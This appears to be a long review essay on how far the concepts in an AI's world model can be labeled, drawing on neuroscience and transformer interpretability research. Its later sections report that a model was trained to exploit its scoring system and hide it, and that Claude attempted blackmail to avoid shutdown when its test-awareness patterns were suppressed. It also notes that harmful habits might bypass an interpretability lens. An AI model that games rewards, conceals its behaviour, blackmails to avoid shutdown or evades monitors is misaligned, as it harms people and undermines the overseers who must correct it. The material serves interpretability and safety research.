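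Many prefrontal neurons respond to combinations of things, a property called mixed selectivity. Such neurons can be useful because they are hard to label. Suppose that a monkey sees a picture, which is either new (x = 0) or familiar (x = 1), under one of two rules (y = 0 or y = 1). Under the first rule it should press a button for familiar pictures, and under the second for new ones. The correct output is

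x + y − 2xy

This equals 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1, and 0 otherwise. A downstream neuron that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold can't compute this from x and y alone. It can if a third neuron supplies the product xy by firing only for a familiar picture under the second rule, a combination that no ordinary word describes.

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013) that real prefrontal neurons behave this way. Their monkeys had to remember two objects in order, then either recognize or reproduce the sequence. Many neurons responded to particular combinations of object, position and task. Even after the researchers removed each neuron's overall preference for one aspect of the situation, such as the task, a decoder could still recover that aspect from the pattern across many neurons.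 When the monkeys made mistakes, the activity contained fewer distinct combinations, which suggests that the monkeys were using these combinations to do the task.

Later studies found less extreme mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixed selectivity in both areas it compared. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes some monkey prefrontal neurons that respond only to a number or only to a decision, and others that respond to combinations.

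In the medial temporal lobe, mixtures are even rarer. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, asked 16 patients to compare pairs of pictures according to a question, such as which showed the bigger thing. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 responded to particular pictures and 200 to particular questions, with some overlap. Only 50 responded to specific combinations of picture and question, such as a train when the question was which picture was brighter.

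The number of units people could label in a cortex-like AI would therefore depend on which part of the brain it resembled. Mixed selectivity makes individual neurons hard to label, but people can still locate a concept by using a decoder to find a pattern across many neurons. Transformers have a similar problem, called superposition.

### Maps of meaning

An fMRI scanner covers the whole brain but can't distinguish individual neurons. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (2016), Alexander Huth and colleagues scanned seven people as they listened to more than two hours of radio stories. They described each word by how often it appears near each of 985 common words in a large body of text. For every voxel, they worked out which of these 985 numbers best predicted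 its activity, and tested the predictions on a story they had held back.

One voxel might respond to "wife", "mother" and "pregnant", and another mainly to numbers and measurements. Voxels that responded to similar meanings formed patches across much of the cortex, in both halves of the brain, and the patches were in broadly similar places in all seven people. So the predictable layout that other researchers have found for faces and scenes extends, at least roughly, to word meanings.

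The seven people shared a language and a culture, so the study can't separate the effects of innate wiring from those of similar experience. The map is also coarse. A patch that responds to words about family contains an enormous number of neurons, and the map doesn't show which of them, if any, respond to "aunt".

The medial temporal lobe lacks even a coarse map. Neighboring neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, a single wire in the hippocampus picked up one neuron that responded to Vladimir Putin and another that responded to the Taj Mahal. Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that a method that averages over many neurons can't detect concept cells. Location therefore gives people almost no help in finding the brain's most easily labeled neurons.

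### Decoding words and pictures

A map predicts brain activity from words, while a decoder predicts words or pictures from brain activity. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Jerry Tang, Huth and colleagues scanned three people for about 16 hours each as they listened to stories. A language model then generated continuations of a sentence, and the decoder kept those whose predicted brain activity best matched the scan.

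The decoder captured the gist better than the wording. When a speaker said that she didn't have her driver's license yet, it produced a sentence about someone who hadn't started learning to drive. Its output matched the story's meaning better than chance at 72 to 82 percent of time points, but more than 90 percent of the individual words were wrong. The sentences sound fluent because a language model generated them, so their fluency doesn't show how much came from the brain.

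A decoder trained on other people's scans performed barely above chance. Tang and Huth reduced this problem in 2025 by aligning a new person's brain activity with that of people they had already scanned at length. This took about an hour of data, which could be recorded while the person watched silent films. *MindEye2* (2024), a picture decoder by Paul Scotti and colleagues, was similarly trained on scans from several people before being adapted to a new one. With 40 hours of scans from the new person, it picked the picture they had seen from 300 candidates about 99 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent with one hour of scans.

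Decoders that use individual neurons have less data to work with. Jamali and colleagues correctly identified which of the nine groups a word was in 36 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. In *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep*, researchers decoded ten patients' memories of a video. Only 37 of 626 signals responded selectively to one of the main characters, and memories of a character were no easier to decode when more of these signals responded to that character. The information seems to have come from broader patterns of activity.

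All these decoders get their labels from stimuli that the experimenters chose, such as a word the person heard or a character on the screen. The decoder learns which brain activity goes with each label, much as a probe learns which activations go with a label in a transformer. These labels are enough to locate a concept, but they don't cover the rest of the brain's activity. The decoder may label a thought unlike anything in its training data as the nearest familiar thing. In the picture test, for example, a decoder that has to choose one of the 300 candidates will do so even if the person is thinking about something else.

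### How much better access would help

Neuroscientists face limits that the makers of an AI would not. The 2005 recordings picked up an average of 47 signals per session from a region with about a billion neurons, or roughly one per 20 million neurons. At 94 pictures per half-hour, testing 10,000 concepts would take 53 hours, but the signals can change within a few hours. A neuron's responses may also drift. Recordings of single neurons during language are even scarcer, and according to *Linguistics and human brain*, they usually cover only a small part of the brain.

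An engineer could record every variable in an artificial cortex, reset it to the same state before each test, and change one variable at a time. With Byrnes's graph of 10 million nodes, a computer could show the AI examples of 30,000 dictionary words and compare every word with every node, for a total of 300 billion pairs. That would find many nodes with one strong preference, as well as second and third preferences that a half-hour session in a hospital would miss.

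Some difficulties would remain even with perfect access. The test could suggest only labels on the list, so a node for an idea without a name would match nothing well, or match several words weakly. Mixed nodes would also remain, and labels alone would not explain a plan.

### A microprocessor as a test case

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much a neuroscientist could learn about a system with full access to it. They applied standard methods from brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors and every wire at every moment. As the chip's behaviors, they used the startup of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

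Engineers already understand this chip. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. It adds two numbers with a circuit built from simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore compare what the methods found with how the chip actually works.

They first removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only some of the games. If removing a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong, a neuroscientist might call it a Donkey Kong transistor, but it performs some simple step, such as part of an addition, that only that game happened to need. The label would be false even though it came from an experiment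 that changed the system and observed the result.

Other methods misled the researchers in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, though they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, one pattern followed the chip's clock and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them didn't reveal that the chip was carrying out a list of instructions.

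The simulation could run the games, so Jonas and Kording could predict everything the chip would do, but the methods didn't explain how the chip did it. The makers of a cortex-like AI would be in the same position once they finished training it. They could run it and record everything, but they would still have to discover what its parts were doing.

The study leaves open the possibility that full access can lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording used fairly simple versions of the methods and observed the chip only while the games started up. They acknowledge that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum. An engineer could design such tests for an AI. A chip is also very different from a brain. Every program uses the same circuits, so the idea of a transistor for one game is especially misleading.

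In other ways the chip was the easier case. It is tiny, its transistors all work alike, and people designed it in parts that already had names. A learned world model may have no equally neat description. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) recommends using methods from neuroscience to interpret AI, then applying the improved methods to the brain. Jonas and Kording advise trying such methods first on a system whose workings people already know, because otherwise nobody can tell a good explanation from a misleading one, such as the idea that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong.

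## Interpretability experiments on transformers: how far labels can be recovered

Researchers have the same complete access to a transformer that Jonas and Kording had to their simulated chip, but nobody designed what a transformer learns, so there is no blueprint to check an explanation against. This makes transformers a good test of Byrnes's argument, since he expects a brain-like AGI to be about as inscrutable as a trained network. As of late 2026, researchers can describe in words part of what happens inside a language model, and can sometimes confirm a label by using it to change the model's answer. But several of their most successful methods depend on these models having learned from text.

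### Three features in two neurons

One way to label a transformer is to check what each neuron responds to, as neuroscientists did with concept cells. This often fails because many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which means that a network can store more features than it has neurons if the features overlap. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's activity that appears to stand for one thing.

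A small example needs only two neurons and three features. The activity of two neurons is a pair of numbers, or a point on a plane, and each feature is a direction on that plane. Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

- tire = (1, 0)
- doorbell = (−0.5, 0.87)
- candy = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's readout is the activity multiplied by the feature's direction, number by number, and summed. If only "tire" is active, the activity is (1, 0). The readout for "tire" is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the readout for each of the other two features is −0.5. If the next layer replaces negative readouts with zero, it recovers the correct values of 1, 0 and 0 exactly.

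This works less well when several features are active. "Tire" and "doorbell" together give (0.5, 0.87), and each has a readout of 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, the patterns cancel to (0, 0) and the information is gone. Superposition is still useful because most features are absent most of the time. Few sentences mention tires, and hardly any mention tires, doorbells and candy.

The example also shows why single neurons are hard to label. The first neuron's activity goes up for tires and down for doorbells and candy, and no word covers that combination. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so they can fit far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

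### Separating and labeling the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the overlapping patterns. Its first half, the encoder, turns a layer's activity into a much longer list of numbers called latents, most of which are zero. Its second half, the decoder, gives each latent a direction and adds up the active ones to rebuild the original activity. Training minimizes

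‖x − Df‖² + λ × (sum of the latents)

Here x is the activity, f is the list of latents (none of them negative), D is the decoder, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for using latents. In the two-neuron example, the activity (1, 0) equals one unit of "tire". It also equals two units of "tire" plus one each of "doorbell" and "candy", because the last two add up to (−1, 0). Both versions rebuild the activity perfectly, but the latents add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so training favors the first. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents, such as 32.

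According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an autoencoder that learns only from reconstruction can't reliably tell apart two features that always occur together in the data. For example, if a certain tire and a certain hubcap always appeared together, the two might share one latent.

The latents also come without names. Byrnes had asked how anyone would find English labels automatically, and since 2023 researchers have had a partial answer. They collect the passages in which a latent is most active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. To score the description, they give it to a language model with new passages and check whether the model can predict which ones activate the latent better than chance.

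By 2024, researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Some hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model would never lie. Two results from 2025 made this goal look much harder to reach.

### Why a high-scoring label can mislead

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, they first paired each latent in one autoencoder with its best available match in the other. They counted a latent as shared if the two directions were close enough.

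Autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared only 30 percent of their latents. On a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each shared 42 percent. Among nine autoencoders trained on the small model, about 35 percent of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding more latents reduced it.

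Many, though not all, of the unshared latents were hard to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the second autoencoder was almost unrelated, so a researcher who had trained only that autoencoder might never have learned that the feature existed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a network's activity but doesn't give a complete list of the features the network uses. Labeling all 131,000 latents therefore would not label the whole layer.

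In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the labels. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the trained weights with random numbers, so the models could no longer predict text. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the random models, generated labels and scored them in the usual way.

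In many cases the labels for the untrained models scored about as well as those for the trained models. The gap was clearest in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones. Scores fell to near chance in another version, which kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. The method can therefore produce high-scoring labels for a network that has learned nothing, as long as the input is consistent.

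Heap and colleagues suggest that text already contains many features, only a few of which are present at a time, and that a random network preserves this structure. A latent in a random transformer might respond only to the word "tire". The label "the word tire" would then be accurate and earn a high score, even though the network has learned nothing about tires and can't use the word to predict anything.

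A good score therefore shows that a label predicts when a latent is active, but not that the network learned the concept or that the latent affects what the network does. A cortex-like model that started from random weights might have many accurately labeled units before it learned anything useful. To show that a label describes knowledge, researchers would have to compare it with labels from a version of the same model with random weights, then test what happens when they change the feature.

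One difference was that the random models' latents tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every depth, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. In chess, where important concepts don't correspond to single symbols, earlier researchers had found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

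### Asking a language model to read the activity

With probes, researchers choose the concept first, so they don't have to search for features. But each probe covers one concept, and it can detect information that the network never uses.

A more flexible tool is the activation verbalizer, a language model that takes another model's internal activity as input and describes it in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers to answer questions about this activity. In one test, a model had to help the user guess the word "tree" without writing it, as in the game Taboo. Given the model's activity, the verbalizer identified the word.

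However, a correct answer may come partly from the verbalizer's own knowledge. Suppose the original text says that Alice was born in Paris, and the verbalizer correctly answers that she comes from France. The first model might have worked out that she is French and the verbalizer detected this, or the activity might contain only the word "Paris" and the verbalizer supplied "France" itself.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared verbalizers with a language model that saw only the original text, not the activity. Both answered questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3, the best verbalizer and the text-only model each averaged 64 percent correct. With Ministral, the text-only model did better, at 68 percent to 61.

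Li and colleagues then created cases in which the verbalizer had information that the other model lacked. The verbalizer often used that information in its answers. It might therefore report that a world model contains information it doesn't have, which would be a serious problem for anyone using the verbalizer to predict what the AI will do.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies the related problem that a verbalizer may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activity and then answer as if it had read that text. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make this reconstruction explicit by first turning the activity back into text that people can inspect, then having a separate model answer questions about it. This makes mistakes easier to find, but recovering the text a model processed does not necessarily reveal what it inferred from that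 text.

### Descriptions that have to carry information

Natural language autoencoders remove the need for questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy, the verbalizer, turns a pattern of activity into a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the original pattern from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the estimate is close, so the text has to contain information about the activity.

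The researchers score each reconstruction by the share of variance it explains. A reconstruction that always produced the average activity would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

These descriptions helped Anthropic find a fault in the training data of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if it had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English question. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

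The researchers also used descriptions to change Claude's behavior. In one case, Claude had planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in activity. Claude then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although only about half of the attempts succeeded cleanly.

A more demanding test used a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the scoring system rated such recipes more highly. AI agents had to work out why the model behaved this way. With a natural language autoencoder, they could identify the cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they revealed features for individual habits but not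 the idea that connected them.

The descriptions contain many false details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. For each one, more than 75 percent of the claims in the descriptions either contradicted the original text or had no support in it. For example, one text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of the singer Jonn Hart, but the description had several other names instead.

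Some unsupported claims might still be true of the model, since it can infer things that the text doesn't state, but this doesn't account for invented names. Still, the descriptions were informative enough that a language model that saw only a description could pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

Both results make sense given what training rewards, since a wrong name of the right kind may help the reconstructor almost as much as the correct one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims recurring at several points in the text were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during their training, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction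 improved. A different training signal, which rewards the description for narrowing down the possible activity patterns, limited the increase.

Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence for a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, which used its descriptions to pick the right activity pattern from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the two networks were working together, and found that simple probes were more accurate than the descriptions for classifying the same patterns.

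### Words the model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens needs no second language model. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers calculate how a small change in the activity at one layer would change the activity at the final layer, from which the model chooses its next word. A Jacobian is a table of such rates of change. They average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts, including the effects on later words, so that the result reflects what a pattern generally disposes the model to write:

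J = average of (change in final activity / change in activity at this layer)

word scores = W × norm(J × activity)

W is the model's own table for converting final activity into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "norm" rescales the numbers. Ignoring the rescaling, suppose a layer's activity is (0.5, 1) and W × J has the rows (1, 2) for "spider" and (2, 0.5) for "ant". The score for "spider" is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5, and the score for "ant" is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. "Spider" is therefore higher on the list, even if the model isn't about to write it.

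Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for the "ant" pattern, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

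The researchers also tested whether the model uses the same concept to answer different kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

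These experiments come closer to explaining how the model uses a concept than a high-scoring label does. They also avoid the mistake behind the supposed Donkey Kong transistor, because it is hard to see why swapping two patterns would make the model give China's capital, language and continent unless it used those patterns to represent the countries.

The lens also helped researchers detect the kind of test awareness that Byrnes expects of a capable AI. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. While the model was reading the emails, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, but when the researchers removed the patterns for such words, it did so in 13 of 180.

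### What the lens leaves out

The lens accounts for only a small part of a model's activity. About 25 words are active at a given point in the middle layers, and together they explain at most 10 percent of the variance. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's word lists are mostly meaningless.

The small part that the lens can express in words strongly affects some tasks. For 90 questions with a hidden step, the researchers built a probe for the unspoken concept and split its direction into that part and a remainder. The part in words explained only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers also kept the concept from returning to a form the lens could read. Most of what a probe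 finds may therefore have little influence on this kind of reasoning.

For other tasks, changing the words that the lens reads makes no difference. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model evidently had another way to keep track of the language, which someone reading only the words from the lens would have missed. Anthropic's researchers warn that a harmful habit could bypass the lens in the same way if the model had practiced it enough.

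The lens also has one entry per token, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" but has no single entry for "prompt injection". Byrnes's example of Alzheimer's disease would have the same problem. If the lens shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader still has to guess how they are connected. A long plan would be much harder to piece together from such a list.

If a brain-like AGI were exactly as opaque as a transformer is in 2026, its makers could build probes for the concepts they cared about, obtain rough descriptions of the AI's thoughts, and check some of these by changing the AI's activity. They still couldn't confirm that they had found every important concept or follow every plan. The phrase "opaque by default" fits this situation, but it would be wrong to describe the AI as 10 million meaningless numbers that nobody can label.

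### A world model without words

A brain-like AGI might be harder to read than the transformers in these experiments, because a world model doesn't have to contain any language. A robot could learn to predict what its camera will see and to move its arm without ever processing a word. Its world model might well have a concept of a dog, but no word for it.

A probe would work much as it does on a transformer, but with marked images of dogs instead of marked sentences. A sparse autoencoder can also find features without words, and an AI that can describe pictures could then label many of those features by looking at the images that activate each one. Labeling would be harder for a feature that tracks how a wet cup will slip in the robot's grip, because a picture might not show what the examples have in common.

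The Jacobian lens would have no vocabulary to use. Researchers could still calculate how each pattern affects the robot's movements, and they might find a pattern that tends to make the robot pull back its arm. But that pattern could represent a dog, a hot stove or a flying ball, so the movement alone wouldn't identify the concept.

Natural language autoencoders would face a different difficulty, because they rely on the model's existing ability to use language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with copies of the model they want to read, and a copy of the robot's network couldn't write a description. Even with a language model, some early versions produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved, because the reward doesn't require readable English. The researchers prevented this by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by another Claude model.

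Engineers could train a separate language model to read the robot's activity, but experiments in which one language model reads another suggest this would be difficult. When Li and colleagues used Ministral to read the activity of Llama 3, its accuracy on questions about currencies was zero, compared with 79 percent when Llama 3 read its own activity. Ministral's accuracy on the other five kinds of question never exceeded 20 percent. Both models had learned from text, and a robot's model would have less in common with either than they have with each other.

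Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, developed software for applying interpretability methods to world models that don't work with language. They found that existing tools were designed for transformers that read a sequence of tokens. These tools couldn't represent an action, a step in an environment or an imagined future, so researchers had to rewrite their methods for each new kind of world model. The new software describes any such model through a few shared operations, such as turning an observation into an internal state and predicting the next state. Researchers can then use probes, sparse autoencoders and experiments that change a model's internal activity on different models without writing new code.

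Challagundla and colleagues use CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, to search these models with words. Their software learns to convert between the world model's internal states and CLIP's, so a person can type a phrase and look for states that match it. The match can only be as good as the conversion. Because the words come from CLIP, the search would probably work better for "dog" than for the feel of a slipping cup, which captions rarely describe.

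Researchers can also test a world model without relying on words, by changing part of its internal state and seeing how its predictions change, as Goodfire did with its simulated car. This is easiest with models that can turn their predictions into images, such as the Dreamer family. I-JEPA, from Yann LeCun's line of research, predicts only internal descriptions of images, so it produces no picture to inspect. Challagundla and colleagues ran their full set of methods only on I-JEPA, where they found differences in structure between layers. They had not yet tested models such as Dreamer at full scale, and none of their results is comparable to exchanging France for China and getting the right answers.

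A brain-like AGI would probably learn language, since people do. Researchers could then calculate a lens from its speech, and some of its concepts might be as readable as those in a transformer. This would depend largely on how closely language was connected to the rest of its world model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that transformers may think in words because words are all they can produce. People also act with their bodies, and some of their conscious thought is visual or spatial. The same paper predicts that a language model that can generate images might also develop a visual part of its workspace, which a list of words could describe only poorly.

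Human development is another reason to expect gaps. Two-month-old infants already have visual categories in their cortex, long before they can speak. When they later learn the word "cat", it may attach to one of those categories. Much else that they have learned about how objects look, move and feel will never get a word, and a lens calculated from speech might not show it.

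## Matching an unlabeled model to one that is already labeled

Nodes in Byrnes's graph have arbitrary numbers but meaningful links to other nodes. If people had a second world model whose entries they could read, they could search it for the same patterns of links and copy its labels to the matching nodes. This might work even if a robot had no word for its concept of a dog, because that concept would still be related to its concepts of cats, leashes and cars.

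### Finding the cat from distances alone

Suppose a labeled model contains three concepts, and a short distance between two concepts means the model represents them as similar. Cat and dog are 1 apart, cat and car are 5 apart, and dog and car are 6 apart. An unlabeled model has three units, A, B and C. A and C are 1 apart, B and C are 5 apart, and A and B are 6 apart.

Only A and C are as close together as cat and dog, so B must be the car. The car is 5 from the cat, and B is 5 from C, so C is the cat and A is the dog. A computer can get the same answer by trying all six possible matches and adding up the differences between the distances:

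| Cat | Dog | Car | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | B | 0 |
| A | C | B | 2 |
| C | B | A | 8 |
| A | B | C | 10 |
| B | A | C | 10 |
| B | C | A | 10 |

Two real models would never agree exactly. If B and C were 5.6 apart and A and B were 5.4 apart, the correct match would have a total difference of 1.2, and the match that swaps cat and dog would have only 0.8. The computer would confuse the cat with the dog but still find the car, because small disagreements between models cause mix-ups between similar things first.

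A model with 10 million units has about 50 trillion pairwise distances, while the missing index contains only about 218 million bits. The distances could therefore contain more than enough information to identify every unit, but finding the best match is a quadratic assignment problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) report that even commercial software fails on problems with fewer than 30 concepts. They developed a faster approximate method for matching image categories to words.

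### Ties and concepts without a counterpart

Matching fails if the distances are too regular. If cat, dog and car were all 5 apart, and so were A, B and C, all six possible matches would have a total difference of zero. Adding concepts can break the tie. For example, a concept of a leash that is closer to dog than to cat would distinguish the two, if the unlabeled model also had that concept.

A worse failure occurs when the unlabeled concepts have no human counterparts. Suppose A, B and C stand for three ways a wet cup can slip in a robot's grip, and their distances happen to be 1, 5 and 6. The computer would label them dog, car and cat, with a total difference of zero. Researchers could reduce this risk by requiring a match to hold across many more relations and by letting the computer leave units unmatched, but then the robot's three concepts would stay unlabeled.

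### Byrnes's search for a readable model

In 2021 Byrnes suggested paying the company that owns Cyc to make its database public. He imagined an interface between Cyc, which people can read, and a trained model. Researchers could also use Cyc's facts to test the match. For example, Cyc contains the fact that air can pass through a screen door. If researchers had matched "air" and "screen door" to the right parts of the AI's world model, that model should contain the same fact. If many facts about one subject conflicted with the world model, researchers would know where to look for mistakes.

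Byrnes guessed that this would cost tens of millions of dollars. Gwern estimated $25 million and thought the money would achieve more if spent on language models, which could already generate common-sense knowledge. Byrnes was happy to use any method that produced unambiguous labels. Another reader proposed training a language model on the small parts of Cyc that were already public, as a cheap way to estimate the value of the rest. Language models have since learned to label features inside other networks, which supports Gwern's view, although the labels are not as precise as Byrnes wanted.

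By January 2026, Byrnes was no longer particularly attached to Cyc. He called for the largest and best open, human-readable world model, built by whatever method works. He expects an AGI's world model to grow to terabytes and to include ideas that people could understand only after years of study, or not at all. A large readable model would give people something to compare the AGI's model with.

Byrnes gave the project three stars out of five. He thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that AGI programmers wouldn't use even an excellent readable model, or that it would be only slightly better than a mediocre one. He expects any match to be fuzzy, with some entries in each model having no counterpart in the other and some groups of entries matching only as groups. He has a small hope that matching could work because, in unsupervised machine translation, software learns to translate between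 two languages from separate texts, without seeing any translated sentences. A fuzzy match would be a poor basis for the mathematical proofs about an AI's goals that he would ideally like, but it might still help someone locate a concept.

### Natural abstractions

How many gaps there are depends on whether an AI forms the same concepts as people. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that it mostly will. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that, for most systems, a small summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it, and that people's ordinary concepts are such summaries. For example, an engineer can usually predict what a gas will do from its temperature, pressure and volume, without knowing where each molecule is. The second claim is that many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same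 summaries.

Byrnes doubted that such a theory could cover everything people care about. He thought it started from objects with a location in three-dimensional space, and "honesty", "solar cell efficiency" and "daytime" are hard to describe in those terms. Wentworth answered that a natural abstraction is information that many parts of the world share, and it doesn't need a location. Daytime is a good example because it affects the light everywhere in a town.

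Suppose that it is day half the time, and that two distant light sensors each read "bright" with a probability of 90 percent by day and 10 percent by night. If the first sensor reads "bright", the probability that the second does too rises from 50 percent to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. But someone who already knows that it is day learns nothing about the second sensor from the first:

P(both bright | day) = P(first bright | day) × P(second bright | day) = 0.81

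"Daytime" accounts for everything the two sensors have in common. A brain or a transformer learning to predict light levels would benefit from having this concept.

Wentworth expects an AI to have some concepts that people lack, but thinks people could learn them. Someone who grew up in a desert may have no concept of snow, but would understand it after seeing some. Byrnes replied that people must also decide how much they care about something new. For example, he said he would have to consult his own feelings to decide whether the welfare of a person emulated on a computer mattered. Wentworth thought an AI could predict such judgments from a model of human reasoning without having human feelings itself. The dispute is more about an AI's goals than its readability, but it shows that a correct label may not tell people everything they need to know about a concept.

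An objection that matters more for matching, from a reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that an abstraction can be useful without being the only useful one, as rival schools in science suggest. The reader remained optimistic because an AI might learn enough abstractions to include the human ones. Matching would then be possible, but many of the AI's concepts would have no human match.

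*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests which concepts are likely to diverge from human ones. Concepts of things people can see, such as dogs and tables, are unlikely to become stranger as an AI improves, since there may be no better way to recognize a dog than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are much more likely to diverge, because people keep replacing them with better ones. Specialized concepts may also diverge, because an AI might invent many for its own tasks, just as people need the concept of a pawn only for chess.

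*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, distinguishes between the hypothesis that learners converge on similar abstractions and Wentworth's mathematical account of abstractions as redundant information. Either could be wrong even if the other is right. The evidence from trained networks bears mainly on convergence.

### Ruthenis's two plans

Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, hopes to read a whole world model at once. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argues that many parts of an AI's mind, such as its planner, will need access to any of its concepts. Ruthenis therefore expects the world model to store all its concepts in a consistent format, so anyone who worked out that format could read all of them.

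Current language models don't clearly have such a store. When researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have missed some of the structure and that more of it will appear in more capable systems.

Byrnes's graph has a perfectly consistent format and is still opaque, so such a format would not be enough. Ruthenis's plan also relies on natural abstractions to make the concepts recognizable, so it depends on the same convergence as matching does.

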